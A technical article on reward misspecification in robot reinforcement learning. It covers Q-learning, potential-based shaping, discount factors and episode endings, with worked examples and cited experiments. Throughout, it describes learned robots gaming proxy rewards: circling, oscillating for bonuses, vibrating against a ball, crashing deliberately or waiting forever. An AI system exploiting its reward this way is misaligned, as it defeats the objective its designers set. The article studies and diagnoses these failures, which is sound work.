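# Misspecified Rewards in Robot Path Planning and the Temporal-Logic Alternative

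## Path planning as reward maximisation

Path planning is the problem of getting a robot from its current position to a goal without collisions. Engineers solve it in two broad ways. A classical planner searches a map for a route before the robot moves. A robot that uses reinforcement learning starts without a route. It tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase its total reward. *The Emergence of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning* (Nguyen, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2025) surveys both approaches, and hybrids of them, for cars, drones and other robots.

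A learning robot's behaviour depends on what the designer chose to reward. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives* (Balakrishnan, Jakšić et al., 2022) warns that a robot with a poorly designed reward can collect the maximum reward and still fail its task or act unsafely.

### Searching a map and learning by trial

Dijkstra's algorithm, the best-known classical planner, treats the map as a network of positions joined by moves, each with a weight such as distance or time. Starting from the robot's position, it repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest total weight until that route ends at the goal. A*, a common refinement, uses an estimate of the remaining distance to examine fewer positions. Both require a model, meaning a record of where every move leads.

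A learning robot lacks that model. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting in which the robot can only try an action, then sense where it ended up and what the move cost. Learning this way is slow. On one of the paper's grid problems, the fastest version of Q-learning, a standard learning method, took 0.33 seconds of computing time on average. A program that explored the whole grid and then ran Dijkstra's algorithm took 0.0025 seconds in total, about 135 times faster.

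There is little reason to use reinforcement learning on a small grid where every move has a fixed result. The case for it is stronger in more complex settings. In *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train magnetically steered microrobots to travel through simulated blood vessels. They note that classical planners typically depend on a map of the whole area, and that repeated replanning can take too long for real-time control. Uncertain motion adds another difficulty. If a wheel sometimes slips, the robot can't learn the map by trying each move once, and has to repeat moves often enough to estimate how likely each result is.

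Georgiev and colleagues also describe a difference in habit that matters more for misspecified rewards than speed does. Planning engineers usually minimise a physical quantity such as time, energy or distance, while reinforcement-learning designers maximise a reward, which they tend to invent to "motivate" the robot. Mathematically, the two are the same problem with the sign flipped. But a designer who invents the numbers can keep adjusting them until the robot seems to behave, and by then it may be hard to say what the total reward measures.

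### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a learning robot's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition probabilities and a reward function. On a grid, the state is the robot's cell and the actions are moves to the four neighbouring cells. For a car, the state would include position, heading, speed and nearby traffic. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the model assumes this chance depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

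A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses an action in each state. Following a policy produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the return is their sum, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward one step later is worth. Because moves can have random results, designers compare policies by their expected return, the average over possible runs. An optimal policy has the highest expected return achievable from every state. Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that involves no randomness.

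A robot on a grid has an obstacle between it and its goal. One way round takes 8 moves and the other takes 12. The designer gives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. On the 8-move route, the reward comes with the eighth move and is discounted seven times, so the return is 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. The 12-move route returns 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31. The optimal policy therefore takes the shorter route, although the designer did not include distance in the reward. With γ = 1, every route that reached the goal would return 1, however long it was. With γ = 0, only the move that reaches the goal would have any value.

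The discount factor is therefore part of the instruction, and a poor choice can make a sensible reward produce the wrong behaviour. Georgiev and colleagues give an example with six positions in a row, numbered 0 to 5, and the goal at 5. Each move incurs a penalty one greater than the number of its starting position, so walking from 0 to the goal incurs a total of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. Pushing against the wall at position 0 incurs a penalty of 1 per step, for ever, so the walk is clearly better without discounting. With a discount factor of 0.9, however, the total penalty is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for pushing for ever and 11.4 for walking, so the optimal policy never leaves the wall. At 0.95 the totals are 20 and 13.1, and the robot walks to the goal.

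Q-learning finds a policy without a model. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm shifts the entry for that move towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. The robot usually takes the action with the highest entry, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one to keep exploring. Murphy traces this in a corridor of three cells, with γ = 0.9 and every entry starting at zero. The first arrival at the goal raises the entry for the final move to 1. The next run raises the entry for the second-to-last move to 0.9, and the run after that raises the entry for the third-to-last move to 0.81, so value spreads backwards from the goal.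 The table converges to the correct values if the robot tries every action in every state infinitely often and the shifts shrink at a suitable rate. Robots with cameras have far too many states for a table, so designers use a neural network instead. This is called deep reinforcement learning, and it loses the guarantee of convergence.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

The rewards in these examples are state-based, or Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state or transition. If the state holds only the robot's position, such a reward cannot favour visiting the charger before the loading bay, because the robot receives the same reward for reaching the loading bay whether or not it has visited the charger. Tasks that depend on order are one reason for the interest in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order of events.

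A robot receives a sparse reward only when it completes the task, such as a reward of 1 on arrival. It receives a dense reward at most steps, such as a reward for each metre of progress. These terms are used loosely, and *Zero-Incentive Dynamics* (2025) notes that only a handful of the studies that blame sparsity for their difficulties define it. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) classes a reward of −1 at every step until arrival as sparse. The label makes sense because a constant −1 doesn't indicate the direction of the goal.

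The true objective is what the designer wants the robot to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. The proxy reward is the function that the designer writes and the robot optimises. Reward misspecification occurs when the best policy under the proxy is not good under the true objective.

Even a reward of 1 on arrival can be misspecified if the designer wants the robot to arrive undamaged. Suppose the 8-move route runs beside an open stairwell, and 30% of the runs along it end in a fall and earn nothing. Its expected return is 0.7 × 0.48 = 0.33, still above the 0.31 of the safe 12-move route. The optimal policy therefore takes the stairwell route, and would do so until the risk of a fall passed 34%.

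Reward hacking is behaviour that earns high proxy reward while failing the true objective. To make this exact, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with three equally important rooms. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone earns more than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the owner rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible.

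That second proxy is safe only because the robot has so few choices. Skalse and colleagues prove that when every randomised policy is allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every reward a robot designer could write is hackable by that standard, so knowing that a reward is hackable does little to help predict whether a particular robot will misbehave.

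Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a more usable test. They start from a baseline policy that represents ordinary behaviour, and require a proxy to correlate with the true reward under that baseline. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the baseline's. One of their cases is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives normally. When the researchers trained the cars to maximise average speed, the correlation broke down and total commute time ended up worse than under the baseline. The example also suggests that competent designers write bad proxies because they picture normal behaviour when they choose the reward, and optimisation then leads the robot to behave differently.

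### Wrong reward, failed learning or changed environment

A robot can behave badly for three different reasons, and only a wrong reward counts as misspecification.

Learning may have failed to find the best policy. Georgiev and colleagues ran Q-learning on a grid where moves went as commanded 99.9% of the time. With no exploration (ε = 0), the paths it produced over 100 runs ranged from 64 to 27,731 steps. With ε at 0.25 or more, no path exceeded 67 steps. The costs were the same throughout, so the cost function was not at fault, but someone watching the robot wander for 27,731 steps might have started rewriting it.

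The training environment may also differ from the real one. For example, a simulated floor may be less slippery than the real floor. A subtler version is goal misgeneralisation, which *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes as competently pursuing a goal that gave good results in training but gives bad ones in new situations. If the goal was at the east end of every training map, the robot may have learned to go east, and it will go there efficiently even when the goal is in the west. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that this can happen with a perfectly specified reward and that misspecification can produce similar failures, so the robot's behaviour alone does not identify the cause.

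Designers can often identify the cause of a robot's bad behaviour by calculating the returns of that behaviour and the behaviour they wanted, in the training environment and under the reward as written. If the bad behaviour scores higher, the reward is wrong, and a better learning algorithm would only find that behaviour more reliably. If the wanted behaviour scores higher and the robot never found it, learning failed. If the robot did well in training and badly elsewhere, the change of environment is the likely cause.

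In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) similarly argue for evaluating a reward function separately from the learning algorithm. One of their checks is whether the reward function ranks pairs of trajectories as people do. Bad behaviour can have several causes at once, and in deep reinforcement learning it is usually unclear how far the learned policy falls short of the best one. An experiment that reports only bad behaviour is therefore weaker evidence of misspecification than one that also compares the returns.

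### Why designers rarely use the sparse reward alone

Rewarding a robot only for completing the task is the obvious way to avoid rewarding the wrong thing, but the robot must then complete the task by accident before it can learn anything. A robot that picks among four moves at random will follow one particular 8-move route in 1 attempt out of 65,536, and one particular 20-move route in about 1 out of a trillion. In practice, random wandering reaches the goal more often than this because many routes lead there, including ones with detours, but the odds still fall steeply with distance.

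Sparse rewards can fail even with faster simulation. Sun and colleagues built a simulator that runs 4,096 environments in parallel and used it to train microrobots with feedback only at the goal or on a collision. In most settings, training rarely converged reliably within 500 iterations, or about 98 million recorded moves. The resulting policy was usable only on the smallest open map and got markedly worse as the maps grew.

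Designers respond by adding rewards along the way. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 included shaping rewards, which are extra rewards meant to speed up learning, and that two more arguably did. They say shaping is tempting partly because much of the value of a drive becomes clear only at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that produced it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) states that a navigating robot needs a guiding signal to learn quickly, but that a badly chosen signal can distract it from the task.

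Some designers avoid rewards based on distance to the goal. *Towards Safe Maneuvering of Double-Ackermann-Steering Robots with a Soft Actor-Critic Framework* (2025) concerns robots that steer with both axles and often need awkward manoeuvres to line up with the goal. A distance-based reward would penalise those manoeuvres, so the designers gave a reward of −1 for each step until arrival and 1 on arrival. To make training with this reward feasible, they relabelled failed runs as successes. The algorithm treats a position that the robot did reach as if it had been the goal. They still added a penalty of 10 for coming within 5 centimetres of an obstacle and a penalty of 100 for leaving the permitted area.

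## Rewards for moving towards the goal

A designer who finds an arrival reward too sparse can also reward the robot for getting closer to the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated bicycle to balance and then ride to a distant goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The bicycle rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

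Simple geometry shows why the bicycle could collect more reward by circling. Suppose it earns reward for each metre it gains on a distant goal and loses none for retreating. Each lap of a circle with a radius of 30 metres includes 60 metres of rewarded approach and 60 metres of unpenalised retreat. The lap is 188 metres long, so riding straight at the goal would earn reward about three times as fast. But the reward stops when the bicycle reaches the goal, so a bicycle that keeps circling eventually earns more.

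*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a similar failure in robot football. The designer wants the robot to score goals and adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tries to score. If each touch earns 1 and the robot can touch the ball at every step, the touches are worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total at γ = 0.99. A goal that ends the run would have to be worth more than 100 for scoring to be the better policy.

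Andre and Teller (1999), in *Evolving Team Darwin United*, designed a football score that prevents this. They used genetic programming, which repeatedly varies a population of programs and favours those with the best scores. The score rewarded getting near the ball, kicking it, and so on up to scoring and winning, with each success worth more than all the lesser ones combined. A player's kicking score for the whole game could change the total by only a hundredth of a point, however often it kicked. The team finished in the middle of the rankings at the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. However, a cap like this requires a record of the whole game, whereas a state-based reward gives the robot as much for its hundredth touch as for its first.

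### A bonus the robot can collect for ever

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the bicycle problem to a line of positions. Three forward moves bring the bicycle next to the goal, and a fourth reaches it and earns 100. Every other move earns −1. The designer then adds a bonus of 3 to each of the first three forward moves, so each of them earns 2, while a backward move still earns −1. Moving forward and then back therefore earns 1 in total and leaves the bicycle where it began.

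Whether the bicycle should exploit this depends on the discount factor. The two returns are:

Going to the goal: 2 + 2γ + 2γ² + 100γ³

Oscillating for ever: 2 − γ + 2γ² − γ³ + … = (2 − γ)/(1 − γ²)

At γ = 0.99, going to the goal is worth about 103 and oscillating about 51, so the optimal policy still goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, the values are about 106 and 501, and the optimal policy never reaches it. The two values are equal at γ ≈ 0.995. A designer who raised γ to make the robot plan further ahead could therefore turn a harmless bonus into one that keeps the robot from reaching the goal, without changing the reward function.

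The same mistake still causes modern algorithms to fail. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* reports experiments with simulated robots on 9-by-9 grids where a wall or a strip of lava, with one opening, crossed the route. One group received a bonus for every reduction in straight-line distance to the goal and no penalty for any increase. None of the 20 runs learned the task, and the trained robots looped in nearly every test. Episodes that ran out of time had collected between 11.0 and 11.5 in bonuses. When robots were also penalized for increases in distance, the comparable figure was between 2.05 and 2.50, and their final success rate was 97% on the wall maps and 61% on the lava maps.

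The researchers also calculated that stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells could earn a discounted total of about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. This is better evidence of misspecification than the circling bicycle, because there is a record of the bicycle's behaviour but not of how the returns compared.

### Waiting behind a wall

A designer can penalize the robot at every step for its distance from the goal. The robot can't gain by moving in a loop, because there is no bonus to collect. But this penalty causes problems when the only path to the goal first leads away from it.

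A robot stands behind a wall with the goal 1 metre away on the other side. If it waits there for ever, it receives a reward of −1 per step, for a total discounted reward of −1/(1 − γ). If it makes a 20-step detour at a distance of about 5 metres from the goal, it receives about −5 per step until it arrives and 0 afterwards, for a total of about −5(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ).

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
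| Wait behind the wall | −10 | −100 |
| Go round | −44 | −91 |

At γ = 0.9 the optimal policy is to wait for ever. The robot goes round only if γ²⁰ is greater than 0.8, which requires a discount factor above 0.989. Even at 0.99, the longest detour worth making at that distance is 22 steps, which a robot that chooses 100 actions a second takes in less than a quarter of a second. A higher discount factor solves the problem here, although it caused one in the bicycle example.

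The robot may stay behind the wall even when going round is the better policy. At γ = 0.99, the detour is only slightly better, with a total discounted penalty of 91 against 100 for staying. To discover this, the robot must first get through a stretch where each step is penalised five times as heavily as waiting. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning*, blame this kind of trap for failures to learn in drone navigation. They observe that a drone that greedily reduces its straight-line distance to the goal is prone to getting stuck and failing to get around complex obstacles. So depending on the discount factor, the robot may be stuck because the reward is wrong or because it failed to learn the better policy.

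### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that speeds up learning in some tasks and never changes which policy is best. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to each state. States nearer the goal would usually have higher potentials. For a move from s to s′, the robot receives its ordinary reward plus

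F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the same discount factor that the robot uses for its return. A move to a higher potential usually earns a bonus, and a move back incurs a matching charge.

The proof is short. Suppose the robot passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. Its discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the run never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded, then γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero and only −Φ(s₀) remains. The robot doesn't control where it starts, so shaping lowers the return of every policy from that state by the same amount, Φ(s₀), and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

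Ng and colleagues reach the same result through the values of individual actions, in a proof that Klassen sets out step by step. The correct values in a Q-learning table satisfy

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where R is the ordinary reward and E is the average over possible results of the action. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) inside the average, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

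This is the original equation with R + F as the reward and Q − Φ as the values. Every action in a state loses the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The argument works for any policy, so a nearly optimal policy under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. The shaped reward is unhackable with respect to the original by the strict standard of Skalse and colleagues, because the two rank all policies identically.

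In the bicycle example, Klassen gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. At γ = 0.99, the first forward move now earns −1 + 0.99 × 3 − 0 = 1.97, and moving back earns −1 − 3 = −4. Oscillating forever is worth −100, the same as if each move earned −1 with no bonus, because the bonuses cancel.

The wall example also changes if a potential-based reward replaces the distance penalty, with the potential set to minus the distance to the goal. Waiting forever at a distance of 1 metre earns 1 − γ per step, for a discounted total of 1. The detour earns the same total, whatever its length or the discount factor. Because the totals are equal, any positive reward for reaching the goal makes the detour the better policy.

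Ng and colleagues also prove that the potential form is necessary to guarantee an unchanged optimal policy if the designer makes no assumptions about the MDP. As Parr puts it, for every shaping reward that isn't potential-based, there is some MDP in which it changes the optimal policy. In a particular MDP, such a reward may be harmless. The bicycle's one-way bonus is not potential-based, yet at γ = 0.99 the best policy still went to the goal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 result by characterising all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

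### The first grid experiments

Ng and colleagues tested the idea on a square grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. Each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random direction. A robot heading for the goal would advance roughly 0.8 cells per move on average, so a good estimate of a cell's value was minus its distance from the goal in grid moves, divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, the start is 18 moves from the goal, so its potential would be −22.5.

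They compared learning without shaping, with this potential, and with a potential half as large. They halved it to test whether shaping could still help when the potential was a poor estimate of the true values, and concluded that it could.

Another experiment required the robot to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The robot's position doesn't show which flags it has collected, so the researchers added the flags collected to the state. With n flags collected, the potential was −(5 − n − 0.5)t/5, where t was the estimated number of steps to the goal directly. The potential began at −0.9t and rose by 0.2t with each flag. Later researchers generalised this way of tracking progress by defining potentials on task automata.

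The ideal potential Φ(s) equals the best return available from each state. With this potential, the best shaped return from every state is zero, and the robot can find the best action by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew those values would already have solved the problem, so in practice a potential is a guess at them. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that for several standard algorithms, including Q-learning, a robot that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives no such rewards but starts with Φ(s) instead of zeros as the initial guesses in its table.

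### The potential where a run ends

The proof above assumes that the run never ends. But training runs end at a goal, at a crash or when time runs out, which leaves the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) in the sum. This term depends on where the robot finishes, so it can affect the choice of policy.

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a counterexample in which a robot can end its run in either of two places, each one move from the start. The start has a potential of 0. The first place earns no reward but has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. With shaping, the first is worth 1,000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the robot chooses the first, despite its lack of reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

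The remedy is to treat Φ as zero in whatever state the run stops. In the example, the two moves are then worth 0 and 100, as they were before shaping. Setting the last shaping reward to zero, as Grześ had earlier proposed, doesn't work, because the same imbalance can arise one move earlier. If a run stops at a cell because time is up, the cell's potential counts as zero for that run, but the cell can keep its usual potential in runs that pass through it.

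Setting the final potential to zero can reward a robot for driving into a hazard that ends the run. This happens when all the other potentials are negative, as they are when the potential is minus the distance to the goal, because the robot earns a bonus when its potential jumps to zero. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* calculates this bonus for the lava grid, with distances scaled so that the potential is −1 at the start. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns about 0.12. Driving into the lava is still never optimal, because a run that reaches the goal collects the same total shaping reward plus the arrival reward.

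Early in training, more episodes ended in lava with the straight-line potential than with the arrival reward alone. When robots could see a 7-by-7 area, the figures for the first 500,000 steps were 53% and 23%. With a 5-by-5 view, they were 58% and 19%. Lowering the potential of cells beside the lava did not help, since no potential can penalise the fatal step itself. These failures do no damage in simulation, but they would be crashes for a robot learning on real hardware.

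### Straight-line and path distance

The theorem concerns the best policy and doesn't cover how long the robot takes to find it. A potential based on straight-line distance ignores walls. By Wiewiora's result, using it is like starting the robot with high values for the cells just behind the wall and low values along the detour. The robot has to unlearn those values before it will go around. A potential based on path distance, the length of the shortest route around obstacles, gives the robot much better initial values.

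The grid experiments compared the two in exact potential form, with 10 runs for each combination. The table gives the success rate averaged over all of training, so both fast learning and good final performance raise it.

| Reward during training | Wall, 7×7 view | Wall, 5×5 view | Lava, 7×7 view | Lava, 5×5 view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival only | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| With straight-line potential | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
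| With path-distance potential | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| With one-way bonus | 0.00 | not tested | 0.00 | not tested |

On the lava maps, path distance helped a great deal, while straight-line distance made no clear difference. Robots with only the arrival reward soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening, which path distance leads directly through. On the wall maps, the arrival reward was already enough, and with the smaller view, the straight-line potential slowed learning by a margin well beyond chance.

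The low score for path distance on the wall maps with the smaller view came from three of the 10 runs, in which the robots never learned the task and went round in loops until time ran out. The other seven runs learned it well. One possible cause was a small reward for standing still: with a potential of −1 and γ = 0.99, a robot that doesn't move earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step. The theorem allows for this, because later discounting cancels it. But the learning algorithm works with shorter stretches of a run and rescales the rewards, so it might not have benefited from the cancellation. In the failed runs, an episode that timed out collected more undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal, about 2.6 against 2.1. The researchers then raised the potentials by 1, so that standing still earned a negative reward, but two of 10 runs still failed. The cause remains unknown.

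Zhang and colleagues based the reward on path distance for drones that fly by depth camera. Before training, they ran Dijkstra's algorithm on each simulated scene to find the distance to the goal from every point. The drone earned a reward for each reduction in that distance and a penalty for each increase. Training required a map, but the finished policy flew without one. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* reports that in Zhang and colleagues' tests at 9 metres per second, their highest speed, drones trained with straight-line distance never succeeded, while those trained with path distance succeeded 43.75% of the time.

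This is strong evidence for path distance, but it doesn't test the theorem, because Zhang and colleagues left out the discount factor and capped the reward or penalty for any one step. A cap can bring back the bicycle's loophole. If the cap is 1, a robot that retreats by 3 in one step loses only 1, and then earns 3 by returning in three steps. The drone could exploit this only if it could retreat by more than the cap in one step. Its successful flights through real forests, at up to 7.5 metres per second, are also weak evidence about the reward alone, because a safety filter corrected the policy's commands in flight.

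### Running and walking robots

The claim in Parr's slides that everybody changed how they do shaping after the 1999 paper is an exaggeration for robots. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) observed that most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics had relied on direct rewards for desirable states, which lack the theorem's guarantee. Studies that reported faster learning with potentials had mostly used grids or other simple systems.

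Researchers tested potentials on a simulation of the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot that had to run at commanded speeds and turn on command. The basic reward covered speed, turning, smoothness and the limits of the robot's joints and motors. The researchers added three common shaping terms, for an upright body, a body height of 0.60 metres and well-aligned legs. One version rewarded the robot directly for being in these states. Another used the same terms as potentials and rewarded only improvements in them. The researchers trained both versions, and a third without shaping, 10 times each.

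Potentials made learning only marginally faster, but they made the results more consistent, with a variance between runs of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for direct rewards and 2.03 for no shaping. More importantly, they were far less sensitive to the weight of each shaping term, which the researchers varied from a tenth of its tuned value to 10 times that value. When direct rewards had large weights, the robot pursued the shaping terms and ran less well. A reward for staying upright did the most damage, since a running body naturally leans and sways. The direct reward for body height also kept the robot closer to the designer's guess of 0.60 metres, with an average height of 0.596 metres, compared with 0.639 metres for the potential.

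The experiment also helps to distinguish a wrong reward from failed learning. Without shaping, the robot tended to run with its legs turned inward, probably because this kept it from falling early in training, and it often fell in fast turns. Potential-based shaping corrected the gait and slightly increased the robot's basic reward. Without shaping, the robot had therefore settled on the inward-turned gait and failed to find one that the basic reward favoured more.

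Like Zhang and colleagues, Jeon and colleagues left the discount factor out of the shaping formula, because training was more stable without it. They acknowledge that this technically gives up the guarantee. The size of the sacrifice is easy to work out:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the exact potential-based reward, which cannot affect the best policy. The remaining term directly rewards being in a good state, at 1 − γ of its full weight. The humanoid's discount factor was 0.99, so it received 1% of the direct reward, which is probably too little to matter for a runner's posture. For a robot behind a wall, the remaining term is 1% of the distance penalty. Scaling the penalty down doesn't change which option has the smaller penalty, so unless something else outweighs it, the robot's best policy in the earlier example is still not to take a detour of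 more than 22 steps.

More recent results on walking robots are mixed. *MAPL* (2026) describes a method that learns a reward from preferences about several aspects of a robot's movement, then adds potential differences to it. Removing them slowed learning and substantially worsened final performance on all four locomotion tasks, a much larger effect than Jeon and colleagues found. But adding them to two rival reward-generation methods often made training unstable or caused it to level off early. The researchers suspect that the rival methods produced poorly structured rewards, though the comparison doesn't establish this.

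Potential-based shaping also preserves any fault in the reward it supplements. In the earlier example of a robot that took a short route beside an open stairwell, no potential could make the safe route optimal. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) addresses a similar problem in obstacle avoidance, where the best policy under the original reward passes obstacles with almost no clearance. It penalizes the robot directly for being near an obstacle. The penalty is deliberately not a potential difference, so that the best policy changes to one that keeps the robot farther from obstacles.

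## Step costs, crash penalties and episode endings

Step costs, crash penalties and arrival rewards determine which policy is best, and modest changes to them can decide whether a robot arrives, waits or crashes. Arriving or crashing usually ends the run, or episode, after which no rewards or costs follow. A robot can therefore gain by ending its run early if it faces a long series of costs, or by never finishing if it earns a steady reward.

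### Crashing, waiting and never arriving

Suppose each step costs 1, and the goal pays 10 but is 30 moves away. A wall stands one move away, and hitting it costs 10 and ends the run. Without discounting, the returns are:

Arriving: −30 + 10 = −20

Crashing: −1 − 10 = −11

The optimal policy is to drive into the wall. Crashing saves 29 steps, so arriving is better only if the goal reward and the crash penalty add up to more than 29, and here they add up to 20. The same reward works well when the goal is fewer than 21 moves away, so a designer who tests the robot on small maps won't notice the fault. A low discount factor can also prevent the fault from showing up. At γ = 0.9, distant steps count for so little that arriving returns −9.1 and crashing returns −11. Crashing is better again when γ is above about 0.925.

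A large crash penalty can cause the opposite problem. Suppose steps have no penalty, reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, a crash gives −100, and any attempt to reach the goal has a 0.1 probability of ending in a crash. An attempt has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, while waiting gives 0, so the optimal policy is to stand still. The robot would set off if the penalty were below 90. Standing still is correct if the designer considers a crash ten times as bad as an arrival is good, but the reward is misspecified if the designer wants the robot to make the attempt and chose 100 only because it seemed large enough.

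Some designers reward safety directly. At γ = 0.99, a robot that stays safe forever and earns 1 for every safe step has a discounted return of 100, the same as for touching the ball endlessly in the football example. If reaching the goal earns 50 and ends the episode, the optimal policy is to stay safe and never reach the goal.

Changing only the step reward can produce all three behaviours. The table gives the discounted returns at γ = 0.99 for three step rewards. As in the earlier example, the goal is 30 moves away, the wall is one move away, and the reward is 10 for arriving and −10 for crashing.

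| Reward per step | Crash | Arrive | Wait for ever | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −11 | −18.6 | −100 | Crash |
| 0 | −10 | 7.5 | 0 | Arrive |
| +1 | −9 | 33.5 | 100 | Wait |

The robot heads for the goal only if the step reward is between about −0.70 and +0.10. The step reward affects the best policy because the robot's choices affect how long a run lasts. If every run had the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward would change all returns equally and leave the best policy unchanged.

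*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from demonstrations or learned rewards, isolates this effect. In two of its tasks, the learner can move between two states until time runs out or end the run early. Every reward is +1 in one task and −1 in the other, so the best policy is to continue in the first and stop in the second. Many implementations of imitation learning wrongly value the end of a run at zero, which biases them towards stopping or continuing. Such an algorithm can score well because its bias happens to suit the task. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports a similar result for idealised learning agents, which seek or avoid termination depending on the sign of their rewards.

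### Time limits

A time limit may be part of the task, as when a delivery is worthless after noon. More often, designers stop a run only to restart the simulator. The learning algorithm should treat these cases differently. After a move that ends the task, Q-learning leaves the future-value term, γ max Q(s′, a′), out of its update because no more reward can follow. *ReBound* (2026) shows how this cuts off the estimated return at the first collision in a driving task. If a designer merely interrupts a run, the algorithm should keep the term. Otherwise, the robot learns to ignore rewards it could have earned after the interruption.

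When a time limit really does end the task, it affects the three examples differently:

- **Crashing early.** With a limit of 10 steps, waiting returns −10 and beats crashing, but the robot can't reach the goal in time. Any limit that allows 30 moves makes waiting cost at least 30, so crashing remains the best policy.
- **Standing still.** Waiting is free, so a limit alone changes nothing. If running out of time also incurs a penalty above 1, the robot does better to accept the 10% risk of a crash.
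- **Never arriving.** With fewer than 69 steps left, staying safe until the end is worth less than the goal's 50. But the robot can do better still by loitering beside the goal and entering on the last step. Each step of delay earns 1 and reduces the discounted value of the goal by at most 0.5.

The robot can time its arrival like this only if its state includes the time remaining, because otherwise it can't tell the last step from any other.

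A penalty for running out of time can also make a deliberate crash worthwhile. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) describes a driving reward with a penalty of 10 for a timeout and a penalty of 1 plus the car's speed in metres per second for a collision. On these two terms alone, a stuck car loses less by hitting something at any speed below 9 metres per second than by running out of time. The full reward has other terms, so this calculation doesn't show that the trained car would crash deliberately.

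### Ending the run at a collision

Designers also have to decide whether a collision should end an episode. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* describes a simulated robot arm steering around two pillars. In preliminary runs where a collision ended the episode, the arm trained without a penalty for being near the pillars ended up colliding every time. The paper attributes this to failed learning. That is plausible, since the final reward included 5 for reaching the goal, but the paper doesn't compare the returns from crashing and reaching the goal. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through a pillar with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

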